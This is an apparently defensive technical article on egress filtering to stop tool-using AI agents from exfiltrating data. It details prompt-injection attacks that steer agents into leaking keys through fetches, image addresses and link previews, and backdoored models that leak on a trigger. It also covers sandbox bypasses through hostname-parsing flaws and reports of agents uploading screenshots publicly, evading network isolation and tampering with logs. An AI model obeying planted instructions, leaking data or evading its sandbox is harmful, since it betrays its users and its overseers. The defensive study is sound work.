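# Egress filtering as a defense against data exfiltration by tool-using AI agents

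## What egress filtering does for an AI agent

Egress filtering restricts the traffic that leaves a computer or network by limiting which destinations a program may reach and what kinds of request it may send. Developers now apply it to tool-using agents, which are language models whose outputs trigger actions such as running code, fetching web pages or calling online services. These agents often work with private data. Exfiltration is the transfer of such data to someone not entitled to it. An egress filter is meant to prevent exfiltration even when an outsider has tricked the agent or the agent misbehaves on its own.

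The agent's code usually runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment with limits on files and network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the sandbox for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Programs in this sandbox reach the internet only through a filtering proxy, a program outside the sandbox that decides what to forward. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* puts egress control first among three measures that the company's red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, considers mandatory for coding agents.

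### One attack from start to finish

For example, a company might keep its source code in a private GitHub repository and let the public report bugs, which GitHub calls issues, on an open page there. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug described in one of these issues. The agent can read the private repository and holds a 128-bit access key for one of the company's services. The key is only 32 characters long in hexadecimal.

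The language model in the agent produces only text. An ordinary program around it, often called the harness, scans that text for tool calls, which are passages in an agreed format that specify an action, such as fetching a particular page or running a particular command. The harness performs the action, adds the result to everything the model has received so far, and runs the model again. The agent's first tool call fetches the issue, so the issue's text becomes part of the same input as the developer's request.

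Now suppose a stranger wrote the issue. Below a believable bug report, the stranger added a paragraph telling any AI agent to look up its access key and include it in a request to a web address the stranger controls. The model follows these instructions, using one tool call to read the key and another to send it in a request to that address. The stranger's server logs every request, so the key is now in the log. The agent can go on to fix the bug, and the developer may notice nothing.

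In indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated it against Bing's chatbot, among other systems. The attack is indirect because the attacker never talks to the model. The programmer Simon Willison explains that it works because everything a model receives ends up as one sequence of tokens (fragments of text), and models cannot reliably tell from that sequence whose instructions they should follow.

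Such attacks occur outside the laboratory, but they are rare. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million GitHub issues, comments and pull requests (proposed changes to code) for text that GitHub hides from people but agents receive in full. They confirmed 43 attacks, 19 of which tried to steal secrets such as access tokens. The true number is higher because the search did not cover visible instructions. They then replayed the 43 attacks against five recent models with dummy tools. Four of the models never carried out a planted instruction, while the smallest did so in 8 cases, including 4 of the 19 attempted thefts.

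The replay is weak evidence that better models will make the filter unnecessary, because it allowed each model only one response and used only text that strangers had happened to post. *GitInject* (2026) tested deliberately built attacks against working GitHub automation. It found frontier models increasingly resistant to instructions in issues and pull requests, yet three of the five attacks of this type succeeded. A defender cannot know in advance what text the next issue will contain, and one successful attack is enough to lose the key.

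### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The coding agent has all three because it reads the private repository, reads an issue that anyone could have written, and can send requests to the internet. Removing any one of these capabilities prevents this theft.

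Two of the three are hard to remove here, because the agent cannot fix code it cannot read, and the bug description is itself the untrusted content. The company can reduce the private data somewhat, for instance by keeping the access key outside the sandbox and having a proxy attach it to approved requests, but the agent still needs to read the repository. That leaves external communication, which Willison (2026) considers by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the agent much less useful. He was commenting on Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outbound requests, and particularly approved of its use of fixed rules rather than the judgement of another model, which malicious text could also mislead. Vendors had mostly arrived at the same approach by trial and error. Willison had collected a dozen or more thefts from commercial products by mid-2025, and the vendors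 stopped almost all of them by blocking the route out.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives a more general reason. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an action that does harm in the wrong circumstances. The most effective injections now resemble the tricks fraudsters play on office staff, and they are about as hard to recognise as lies. OpenAI therefore wants systems that limit the damage when the deception works. Companies similarly cap the refunds a customer-service employee can grant because they assume some customers will fool the employee.

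However, external communication includes more than connections to unfamiliar servers. *GitLost* (Levi, July 2026) describes an attack by the security firm Noma on GitHub's own agent service. A public issue caused the agent to fetch a file from a private repository and post it as a public comment beneath the issue. The data left through GitHub, which any filter for a coding agent on GitHub has to permit. Noma used its own test repositories, and the agent had permission to read private ones, so the case shows that such an attack is possible but is little evidence of how common such attacks are. An egress filter removes the third element of the trifecta only to the extent that it controls every route by which an outsider could receive data.

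Even a perfect filter would not stop the stranger's injected paragraph from reaching the model, and the model might still obey it. Greshake and colleagues listed harms that don't require stealing data, including false summaries, biased search results and an assistant that stops working. In the census by Nakibly and Babo, 24 of the 43 attacks had aims other than stealing data. Sixteen tried to put the agent to work for the attacker, in one case by having it add a hidden advantage for one user to a small game program. Eight tried to dictate the agent's verdict, for instance that an issue had passed a security check. Our coding agent could also delete tests, report a repair that it never made, or write a weakness into the product. If the company then merges that code and runs it on a machine without a filter, data may leak through the weakness long after the agent has finished.

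The filter also depends on other controls. Anthropic pairs network isolation with file isolation because, it says, an agent that can alter system files could escape the sandbox and regain network access. NVIDIA has the same concern. Its other two mandatory measures block writes outside the agent's working folder and writes to configuration files, some of which start programs outside the sandbox.

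### Who or what is sending

How strong a filter must be depends on the sender. The easiest case to defend against is the one in the running example, where an outsider's text tricks an agent that would not otherwise leak data. The attacker wrote the text in advance and usually cannot see the sandbox, the filter's rules or the result of a failed attempt. The attack also relies on an agent that is otherwise working on its assigned task, so if the request to the attacker's server fails, the agent has no reason of its own to try another route. An allowlist, which blocks every destination not on it, should therefore stop many such attacks.

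Some attackers study their targets first, though. Nine of the 43 attacks on GitHub named the target agent's real tools or output fields, which the attackers could have learnt only from the project's published workflow. One asked the agent to store an access token where a later step of the automation might publish it, so the agent would never have had to contact an unfamiliar address.

Malicious code inside the sandbox requires more of the filter. Coding agents install packages and run scripts that other people wrote, and *Sandlock* (2026), a design for confining agents' code on Linux, assumes that an attacker may have influenced some of it. Such code doesn't need the model's cooperation, so the model's good training doesn't protect against it. It also doesn't have to go through the agent's tools. NVIDIA points out that a check on tool calls can examine the command that starts a script, but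 not the programs that the script then starts. The filter therefore has to work at a lower level, where it covers every process, and be designed for code that tries many routes and disguises what it sends.

A deceived agent can give an attacker remote control with a single outbound connection. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), a malicious issue induced a coding assistant to connect from its container to a server that the testers controlled. The testers used that connection to run commands and found that they could reach cloud storage containing copies of other repositories. Blocking the connection would have stopped both the remote commands and the access to data.

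A backdoored model belongs with malicious code because it too is built to steal data. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) trained agents to respond to certain cues in a conversation by looking up stored information about the user and sending it out in what looked like an ordinary search request. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the cues triggered the theft more than 94% of the time across three families of models, while scores on a general test of conversation fell by less than 1%. The backdoor would therefore be hard to notice for a buyer who tested only the model's usefulness. The experiment used synthetic data, and the attack requires that someone has tampered with the model's training and that the agent can reach a server that the attacker controls or that has too few restrictions. An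 egress filter directly addresses the second condition. Incoming traffic also matters, since the attacker's replies could steer the agent towards revealing more in later turns.

The hardest sender to contain is a capable agent that looks for a way out to finish its task, even with no outsider involved. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) reports what the firm Glow Labs found when developers asked agents to prove that a user interface fix worked. GitHub accepts images for a pull request only through the browser, and the agents were working from the command line, so some put the screenshots in public repositories instead. Glow Labs counted over 13,000 internal images from developers at more than 300 organisations, including customers' billing records. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method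 as a reusable skill and uploaded over a thousand images and recordings within a week.

In these cases, the agents used a legitimate service, often under the developer's own account, and found a route that nobody had thought to forbid. There was no hostile server to block and no planted instruction to detect. Not every such agent is so open about what it does. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) refers to recent incidents in which agents bypassed network isolation, and to audits which found that some had tampered with logs. The filter must withstand an agent that searches for a way out, understands the system, can read error messages and can change its plan. Its rules have to cover what the agent does at permitted destinations, and the agent must not be able to access the filter's settings or records.

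This ranking is based on how little the defender can assume. It does not measure likelihood or damage, and a skilled malware writer may well hide data better than an agent that is only trying to attach a picture.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. Even if the program can read only what the customer grants it, it may do its job badly or pass the data to its owner. Bad work shows up as wrong results, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad work short of certifying the program, but he had some hope of preventing leaks, a task he called the confinement problem. Egress filtering for AI agents likewise tries to prevent leaks and does not address bad work.

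Lampson sorted the ways a service can leak data into three groups. Storage channels are places where the service can write and an outsider can later read, such as a file. Legitimate channels carry an intended message in which the service can hide another. His example is the bill, whose exact amount could encode the customer's data. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. For example, a program can slow the computer down and speed it up in a pattern that another program detects by timing its own work. For the coding agent, a public repository is a storage channel, a request to a permitted search service is a legitimate channel, and the choice of which harmless page to fetch, or when, can serve as a covert channel.

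Confinement is certain to work if the confined program may not call any other program. Lampson dismissed this rule as impractical, and it is also impractical for a coding agent, which has to reach package registries, documentation and very often the model itself over the network. Without total isolation, the defender must list every channel and block each one, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Where blocking a covert channel would be too burdensome, he proposed limiting how much data it can carry. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise Steven Lipner's 1975 reply as saying that a system can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels appears to slow it unreasonably.

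Lipner's optimism about legitimate channels is hard to extend to agents, because their permitted services accept free text, files and code. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) extends Lampson's setting from programs that somebody specified to agents that have learnt their behaviour and act strategically, so the defender cannot tell in advance what they will try.

Since some channel will nearly always remain, a filter should be judged by what can still leave, to whom, and how fast, rather than just by whether it is on. The recipient matters because anyone can read a comment on a public issue, while only the operator of a package registry may be able to read its log. Speed matters because secrets differ so much in size. Through a channel that carries one bit per request, leaking the 128-bit key takes 128 requests, while leaking a ten-megabyte repository takes 80 million. A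 filter that lets the key leak in an afternoon could therefore still keep most of the company's source code from leaking for years.

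## Listing the routes by which data can leave

Lampson's defender has to list every channel. For an AI agent, the natural place to start is the tools that the harness offers the model. For each tool, the defender asks what request it causes, which machine sends that request, and which filter would inspect it. Some requests also result from the agent's output without a tool call. For instance, a chat window may load an image that the answer refers to, and the harness contacts the model provider at every step.

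Documentation answers many of these questions, but recording a real run can reveal traffic that nobody thought to ask about. StepSecurity, which sells monitoring for automated builds, recorded one run of GitHub's Copilot coding agent. The run began with two helper processes, one that contacted GitHub's Copilot service and another that downloaded ten packages from npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. Neither would have appeared in a list of the commands that the model issued.

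The table below applies the three questions to an agent that runs on a developer's computer and executes its shell commands in a sandbox. Connectors and tool servers are programs that link the agent to services such as GitHub or Gmail, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Telemetry is usage data that a program sends to its maker or the company running it.

| Route | Request it causes | Machine that sends it | Filter that could see it |
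|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | Any connection that a command, or a program it starts, tries to open | The sandbox | The sandbox's proxy |
| Web fetch | A request for an address that the model supplies | The user's computer or the vendor's servers, depending on the product | The fetch tool's own rules, plus the office network if the request starts there |
| Web search | A query in free text | Usually the model provider's servers | The provider's own filter |
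| Connectors and tool servers | Calls to a service, with text that the model writes | The user's computer, or the operator's servers if the tool server is remote | A filter around the tool server |
| Browser control | Page loads, form entries and uploads | The user's browser | Browser policies and the office network |
| Images in the answer | A request for the image's address | The app or browser showing the answer | That app's own check, and the office network |
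| Links in the answer | A page load, if someone clicks | The user's browser | Browser policies and the office network |
| Link previews in chat applications | A page load without a click | Usually the chat service's servers | None that the customer runs |
| Name lookups | A query containing the hostname | The sandbox, or the proxy on its behalf | The server that answers lookups |
| Calls to the model provider | Prompts, file contents and tool results | The harness | A proxy around the whole agent, which has to allow them |
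| Logs and telemetry | Records of commands, queries and addresses | The harness, its tools or the filter itself | A firewall around the whole computer |

Name lookups are easy to overlook because they happen before a connection opens. A lookup requests the numeric address for a hostname, and that request can reach a server run by the domain's owner. Text hidden in the hostname can therefore reach the owner even if the filter blocks the connection itself. Many filters allow lookups because programs need them to connect. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't let commands make lookups directly. Its proxy looks up a name only after checking it against the allowlist, so it never sends out a name that isn't on the list.

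### Why the sending machine matters

An egress filter can only stop traffic that passes through it. Sandboxed shell commands have to use the sandbox's proxy, but the model provider may run the agent's web searches on its own servers. Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch* explains that in that case the query travels with the rest of the conversation. A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can't distinguish this from any other call to the model, and the provider's servers send the search request itself.

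Tools with the same name can send data from different machines. Claude Code fetches web pages from the developer's own computer. In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, Anthropic's servers fetch the pages, according to the company's guide for business customers. The shell's allowlist doesn't limit these fetches in either product. Anthropic also offers a version of its desktop app for companies that get Claude through another provider. In that version, the user's device fetches the pages, and the app checks every address, including redirects, against the same allowlist that governs shell commands. A defender therefore has to list the routes separately for each product.

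A single task can send data from two places. Cowork can run code in Anthropic's cloud and load web pages through the browser on the user's computer, even while the user steers the task from a phone. A corporate proxy may also cover only some parts of an application. Anthropic notes that three parts of its desktop product make network connections and do not all use the same method to select a proxy.

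The sending machine also determines who can notice a theft. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a 2025 attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that reads web pages and connected accounts for up to half an hour and then writes a report. The attacker sends the victim an email with hidden instructions. When the victim asks Deep Research to go through the day's emails, the agent takes an employee's name and address from another email and includes them in a request to the attacker's server. Radware's researchers needed several attempts to find wording that the agent would follow, but the final version worked every time in repeated tests.

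OpenAI's servers sent this request without it crossing the customer's network, so the customer's web gateway, browser policies, computer monitoring software and any egress filter in its office would all have missed the theft. Radware sells protection for AI agents and has a commercial interest in such findings, but this conclusion follows from where the request started. In The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, OpenAI confirms that it received the report, and Radware says it had not seen anyone use the attack in practice.

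OpenAI fixed the flaw by early August 2025, about seven weeks after Radware reported it. OpenAI now checks whether Deep Research's searches and page visits would pass information from the conversation to a third party. If so, it blocks the request or asks the user first. Only OpenAI could add this filter. The customer could have disconnected the mailbox or stopped using the agent, but would have lost the feature.

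### Images and link previews

An agent can leak data without any network tool if the program that displays its answer loads images. Chat models usually write in Markdown, a text format that represents an image by its address. The program requests that address as soon as the answer appears, and the address can contain text from the conversation. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) describes how Roman Samoilenko demonstrated this against ChatGPT with a one-pixel image, which a user would be unlikely to notice.

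OpenAI received a report in early April 2023 that ChatGPT could leak data through the addresses of images it loaded, but introduced its first fix only in December, according to *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red. With the fix, ChatGPT's web client checked with an OpenAI server that an address was safe before loading the image. Rehberger tested 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, and the check allowed nine of them, so he could still send a short word one character at a time.

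The iPhone app remained vulnerable to the original attack because OpenAI had built the check into the web client, and every other client needed its own version. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called the fix half-baked and contrasted it with blocking all images from external domains. The security firm Tenable reported a way around the check in December 2024 and published its advisory before OpenAI had deployed a solution (Tenable, 2025).

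OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule, described in its *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). Its agents automatically load an address only if an independent crawler has already found that exact address on the public web. The rule protects only the features that use it. Rehberger warns in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check and may leave it out of what they build. Each new feature that loads addresses therefore needs its own line in the inventory.

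An ordinary link is safer than an image because someone has to click it before any data leaves. Link previews remove this protection. When a message arrives, applications such as Slack and Telegram request the linked page to show its title and a picture. Willison's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (2024) relayed Rehberger's warning about chatbots in such applications. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* (2026) reported that OpenClaw, an agent that people can control through messaging apps, was exposed in its default Telegram configuration. If planted instructions led the agent to put private data into a link, the preview request sent that data out as soon as the agent replied.

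The sandbox's proxy cannot stop the preview, because the chat service usually sends the request from its own servers. At most, the proxy handles the agent's message, which is ordinary traffic to a permitted service. Turning previews off fixes this. OpenClaw has a setting for this in Telegram, and PromptArmor's test server stopped receiving data once previews were off. Slack lets the program that posts a message disable previews for that message. PromptArmor thinks many other combinations of agent and application are exposed. A defender can check a particular combination by having the agent post a harmless link to the company's own server and watching for a visit.

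### What the products' own controls cover

A product's network setting may cover only some of these routes. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the Claude Code sandbox covers only shell commands and their child processes, and developers have to turn it on. The tools that read files, fetch pages and search the web follow separate permission rules, which Claude Code checks before a tool runs. The sandbox's list of permitted domains does not limit the fetch tool, but by default, permitting a domain for the fetch tool also lets sandboxed commands reach it. Local tool servers run outside the sandbox with the developer's full access, as do hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session).

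Shell commands can also run outside the sandbox. A developer can exempt a program that doesn't work inside it, such as Docker. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may also retry it outside, which normally requires approval. But if the developer has already allowed that command to run without a prompt, that permission also covers the retry. Someone who pre-approved a download program to avoid interruptions may have approved its use without any filter. Anthropic provides a setting that disables these retries, and a defender who relies on the sandbox should use it.

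GitHub's firewall for Copilot has a similar gap. GitHub says it applies only to processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, not to MCP servers or the setup steps that prepare the environment.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* also says that the setting doesn't automatically disable every connected app in company-managed workspaces, where administrators have to decide which apps and actions to permit.

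Some security features create outbound traffic of their own. Before Claude Code fetches a page, by default it sends the hostname to Anthropic's servers to check it against a blocklist, though Anthropic usually receives the conversation anyway. When GitHub's firewall blocks a request, Copilot posts a warning on the pull request that shows the blocked address and the command responsible. Anyone who can read the pull request can see the warning, so a defender should check that it cannot reproduce a secret contained in the command.

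### The inventory for the coding agent

Suppose the developer in our example runs the agent on a laptop, and its shell commands run in a sandbox like Claude Code's. The sandbox's allowlist contains GitHub and npm. The agent also has a fetch tool, a search tool that runs on the model provider's servers, a local tool server for GitHub and a browser extension. The agent reports its progress in the team's Slack channel through another local tool server. In the issue, the stranger tells the agent to send the access key to an outside address.

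If the model runs a shell command, the proxy blocks the connection because the address isn't on the allowlist. If it uses the fetch tool, the sandbox's allowlist doesn't apply, and only the permission rules can stop the request. An attacker can try to get the model to use the fetch tool by naming it in the planted text, as the email in Radware's attack did with Deep Research's browsing tool. Blocking shell commands from reading the key isn't enough, because the sandbox's read restrictions don't apply to Claude Code's file-reading tool. The model could read the key with that tool and send it with the fetch tool.

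The company can reduce the gap by putting a filter around the whole agent. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* lists several ways to do this, including a container, a virtual machine and a program that runs the whole Claude Code process inside the sandbox. The container and the virtual machine also need a network policy, because isolation alone does not limit outbound traffic. The next table compares this arrangement with the original one and marks in bold the routes that each filter would miss.

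| Route in the example | Filter around shell commands only | Filter around the whole agent |
|---|---|---|
| Shell command to an outside server | Blocked | Blocked |
| Fetch tool | **Missed** | Blocked unless the site is on the allowlist |
| Local GitHub tool server | **Missed** | Covered, but GitHub is a permitted destination |
| Search on the provider's servers | **Missed** | **Search request missed**; only the model call is visible |
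| Browser extension | **Missed** | **Missed** if the browser runs outside the boundary |
| Image in an answer | **Missed** | **Missed** if an outside app displays the answer |
| Link preview in Slack | **Missed** | **Preview missed**; only the agent's message is visible |
| Lookup of an unlisted name | Blocked for shell commands | Blocked if the boundary also controls lookups |
| Calls to the model provider | **Missed** | Covered, but necessarily permitted |
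| Telemetry from the harness | **Missed** | Covered |

The wider filter controls the fetch tool and the local tool servers, which are the routes most like the original attack. Most of the remaining gaps are easy to close for this task. The agent probably doesn't need a browser extension to fix the bug. The company can turn off link previews for the agent's Slack messages and let developers read its answers in a plain terminal, which doesn't load images. It can also disable web search if the agent can work from documentation on permitted sites.

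Whichever sandbox the company chooses, the agent still has to call the model provider, and those calls include the prompts and every file the agent reads. If the agent reads an access key from a file, the provider receives the key even without an attack. To prevent this, the company has to keep the key where the agent cannot read it, because no egress filter can remove the key and still let the model work on the same text.

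## Choosing where to enforce the filter

A filter around the whole agent can allow or block a request at several points between the agent and the internet. The harness can check a tool call before running it, a proxy can check each connection, and a firewall can check the destination IP address. Different information about the request is available at each point, and a program can get around each check in different ways. Claude Code's sandbox is a good first example because Anthropic has documented the path of a single request in detail.

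### One request through a sandbox

Suppose our coding agent runs npm's command-line program to download a package that it needs to reproduce the bug. In the design that Anthropic describes, the request takes these steps:

1. Claude Code starts npm inside the sandbox. On Linux, a tool called bubblewrap places npm in a separate network namespace, a private copy of the operating system's network with no connection to the real one. On macOS, Apple's Seatbelt framework blocks every connection except the one to the proxy.
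2. npm reads its environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts), finds the proxy's address there and connects to it. On Linux, this connection leaves through a Unix domain socket, which links programs on the same computer. npm then gives the proxy the hostname and port that it wants to reach.
3. The proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, compares the hostname with its lists of allowed and denied domains. If the name is on neither list, Claude Code normally asks the developer.
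4. The proxy looks up the hostname's numeric address. It refuses to connect if the name leads only to local addresses, such as the laptop itself or the address where a cloud server obtains its own credentials.
5. The proxy connects to the registry. npm and the registry set up encryption with each other, and the proxy passes the encrypted bytes in both directions without being able to read them.

If the stranger's instructions make the agent run a command that contacts the stranger's server, the proxy blocks the request because the server isn't on its list of allowed hosts. Unless the developer approves the server, the proxy never looks up its hostname and the key stays on the laptop.

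Claude Code began refusing local addresses in version 2.1.284. Earlier versions connected to whatever address a permitted domain name resolved to, so the owner of a permitted domain could have directed Claude Code to a service on the developer's own machine. Docker's *Network policies* describes a looser rule in an experimental filtering proxy for agent sandboxes, which blocks local and private addresses by default but skips that check for any host the user has explicitly allowed.

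The environment variables only tell programs that use them where the proxy is. The sandbox enforces the filter by having no direct route out, which blocks programs that ignore the variables. Plain ssh and most database drivers do ignore them, so they can't connect even to a permitted host. Traffic that doesn't use TCP, the protocol behind ordinary web connections, can't leave the sandbox at all.

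In a container with the same variables but an ordinary network connection, those programs would bypass the proxy. Malicious code would do so on purpose, but harmless code can do it too. Anthropic gives the example of Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript outside a browser, whose built-in fetch function ignores the variables by default. A defender who can't remove the direct route can have the operating system redirect outgoing connections to the proxy, even if a program ignores the variables.

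Removing the route also breaks some legitimate work, and the quickest workaround often removes the filter. On macOS, for example, git can't reach a repository over SSH from inside Claude Code's sandbox. The developer can exempt git's network commands from the sandbox, but those commands can then reach any host on the internet. Switching the repository to HTTPS also restores access, and it keeps git behind the proxy.

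### Comparing the enforcement points

The table compares six places to enforce a filter. In practice a defender will combine several of them.

| Enforcement point | What it can check | What gets past it | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-level check | The tool and its arguments, such as a command's text or a page's full address | Connections opened by programs that an approved command starts | Little, but prompts interrupt the developer |
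| Hostname proxy | The hostname and port that a program requests | Anything sent to a permitted host, and requests that hide their real destination | Programs that can't use a proxy |
| TLS-terminating proxy | Full addresses, methods, headers and contents | Data hidden in requests that satisfy the rules, and any connection exempt from decryption | Programs that accept only particular certificates |
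| Cloud firewall | Numeric addresses, ports and protocols | Other websites at a permitted address, and often name lookups | Services whose addresses change |
| DNS resolver | The hostnames that programs look up | Connections to a numeric address, and everything sent after the lookup | Programs that need unlisted names |
| No network at all | There is no traffic to check | Files and answers that leave the sandbox by other means | Package downloads, GitHub and, if the harness is inside, the model itself |

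A tool-level check has the most direct access to what the model asked for. It can also cover a search that runs on the provider's servers, which no proxy on the laptop can do. However, it happens before anything runs, whereas the operating system's limits apply to the running process, whatever it does.

Tool-level checks often depend on a person or a model, and both make mistakes. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Claude Code can now leave many of these decisions to a classifier, which misses about 17% of the actions in which an agent oversteps its task.

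Anthropic also describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. All 25 used the same prompt, so the rate may not hold for other attacks. Because the employee had supplied the instructions, a check that compared Claude's actions with the user's request would not have detected anything unusual. Anthropic concludes that only limits on network access and on which files Claude could read would have helped.

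A cloud firewall is a poor tool for choosing between websites, because one IP address can serve many sites and a large service can change its addresses without notice. But it works well for forcing an agent's traffic through a proxy, as bubblewrap or Seatbelt does on a laptop. For agents that run in the cloud, Anthropic recommends a private network with no route to the internet, firewall rules that block all outgoing traffic except to the proxy, and a proxy that applies the allowlist.

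A container with no network interface can still reach a proxy on the host computer through a single Unix socket. Direct connections and name lookups fail inside such a container, so the proxy is the only way out. But containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so malicious code could use a kernel flaw to escape and avoid the proxy. A virtual machine can reach the proxy through a similar private link to the host. It has its own kernel, which makes escape harder, though its safety depends on the software that runs it.

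### Errors in the hostname check

A hostname check is a simple comparison, but Claude Code's has failed in two ways since Anthropic released the sandbox in October 2025. One flaw (CVE-2025-66479) affected users who allowed no domains. The sandbox should have blocked all network access for them, but it let their commands connect to any server.

The bug occurred because the old code restricted the network and started the proxy only if the allowlist contained at least one domain. An empty allowlist, the strictest possible setting, therefore left the network unrestricted. Since Anthropic's fix, the sandbox restricts the network whenever the user has set a network policy, and it starts the proxy only if there are domains to allow.

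INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity as low, at 1.8 out of 10. But anyone who relied on an empty list had no filter at all. They also would have seen no sign of the error, because every legitimate request still worked.

The fix reached Claude Code on 26 November 2025. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports the researcher Aonan Guan's complaint that users had little chance of learning they had been exposed. Anthropic had assigned the vulnerability record to sandbox-runtime, the library underneath the sandbox, and Guan says most Claude Code users don't know this library exists. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-66479* (2025), a copy of the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, also lists sandbox-runtime as the affected product. Defenders should therefore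 search for security notices about a product's components as well as the product itself.

Guan reported another flaw, in which two parts of the system parsed the same hostname differently. The proxy approved the request because the hostname ended in a permitted domain, but the operating system stopped reading at a special character in the middle and connected to a server of the attacker's choice. Guan says the flaw was present from the sandbox's release until version 2.1.90 in April 2026. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its own team had found the problem and shipped the fix in version 2.1.88 on 31 March, three days before Guan's report. Guan objected that the flaw had no CVE number and was not mentioned in the release notes.

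The general remedy is to convert each hostname to one standard form, reject any name with characters not allowed in hostnames, and use the converted name for both the check and the connection. If the proxy checks one version of a name and passes another to the operating system, any difference in how the two interpret it could let data reach a blocked host.

Both flaws were in the code that Anthropic had written around the operating system's protections. Bubblewrap and Seatbelt worked as intended. Anthropic reports that, across its products, established isolation software has been dependable and its custom allowlist proxy was the part that failed. A company that needs its own proxy should therefore probably start with an established one, such as Envoy, Squid or mitmproxy, and write as little new code around it as possible.

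### Decrypting the traffic

Even a correct hostname check relies on a name that the program supplies. In domain fronting, a program opens an encrypted connection to a permitted hostname, then sends an encrypted request for a different hostname that the same hosting company serves. A proxy that relies on the first hostname allows the connection because it can't read the second one.

This trick works only if the hosting company accepts requests in which the two names differ. The defender can't control that, but can use a proxy that decrypts the traffic and compares the names. Decrypting at the proxy is called TLS termination, after TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic.

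Normally, the registry sends npm a certificate, a file that links the registry's name to its encryption key and is signed by an authority the computer trusts. A TLS-terminating proxy instead sends a certificate it made for the registry's name. npm accepts this certificate only because the company has added the proxy's certificate authority to the list of trusted authorities inside the sandbox. The proxy then opens a separate encrypted connection to the real registry. Between the two connections, it can read the whole request.

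A proxy that can read requests can enforce rules based on more than the hostname. Anthropic explains that when Claude Code runs in its cloud, git traffic goes through a proxy that checks which repository and branch the agent is pushing to. The proxy attaches the real GitHub credential only after that check. In Cowork, a decrypting proxy checks that calls to Anthropic's own service carry the token issued for that session. A hostname check couldn't distinguish one customer's calls from another's, because they all go to the same hostname.

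Anthropic placed the Cowork proxy inside the virtual machine because requests from the session can be identified only there. Anthropic's servers can't distinguish them from any other customer's requests. However, code that gained full control of the virtual machine could try to tamper with the proxy, while a proxy on the host would remain out of its reach.

Decryption also lets a company keep credentials away from the agent's commands. Claude Code has an experimental setting that makes its proxy terminate TLS. With this setting on, the developer can "mask" a credential so that sandboxed commands receive a placeholder. When a command sends the placeholder to an approved host, the proxy replaces it with the real credential. If decryption isn't working, the server receives the placeholder and rejects the request, but the credential isn't exposed.

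For our coding agent, the developer should also specify which host may receive the access key. Otherwise, the proxy inserts the real key into requests to every permitted host, including GitHub, where submitted text can become a public comment. Masking covers only sandboxed shell commands, so Claude Code's file-reading tool could still read the real key from a file.

Some programs don't work with a decrypting proxy because they accept only a particular certificate for their service, a practice known as certificate pinning. For these programs, Docker has a bypass mode in which its proxy forwards the traffic without decrypting it. The proxy still checks the domain and port, but it can't insert credentials or detect domain fronting. Using this mode for a broad domain such as github.com would give up most of the benefit of decrypting traffic.

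A proxy can decrypt traffic without inspecting its contents. Docker's proxy decrypts by default, but Docker says the filter checks only domains and warns that domain fronting may still get past it. Claude Code's experimental setting is meant to insert credentials and likewise adds no content filtering. A buyer considering a product that terminates TLS should ask what rules it applies to the decrypted traffic.

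A company that wants its own rules can replace Claude Code's built-in proxy, but it must then provide the whole filter, because Claude Code's allowlist, approval prompts and local-address check no longer apply to traffic sent to the company's proxy. Claude Code has two proxy ports, one for ordinary web traffic and one for other connections, and a sandboxed command can connect to either. A company that replaces the proxy on only one port should not expect the domain lists on the other to limit traffic through its own proxy. A company that only wants to route traffic through an existing corporate proxy can configure that separately and keep Claude Code's allowlist.

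### Name lookups as an open route

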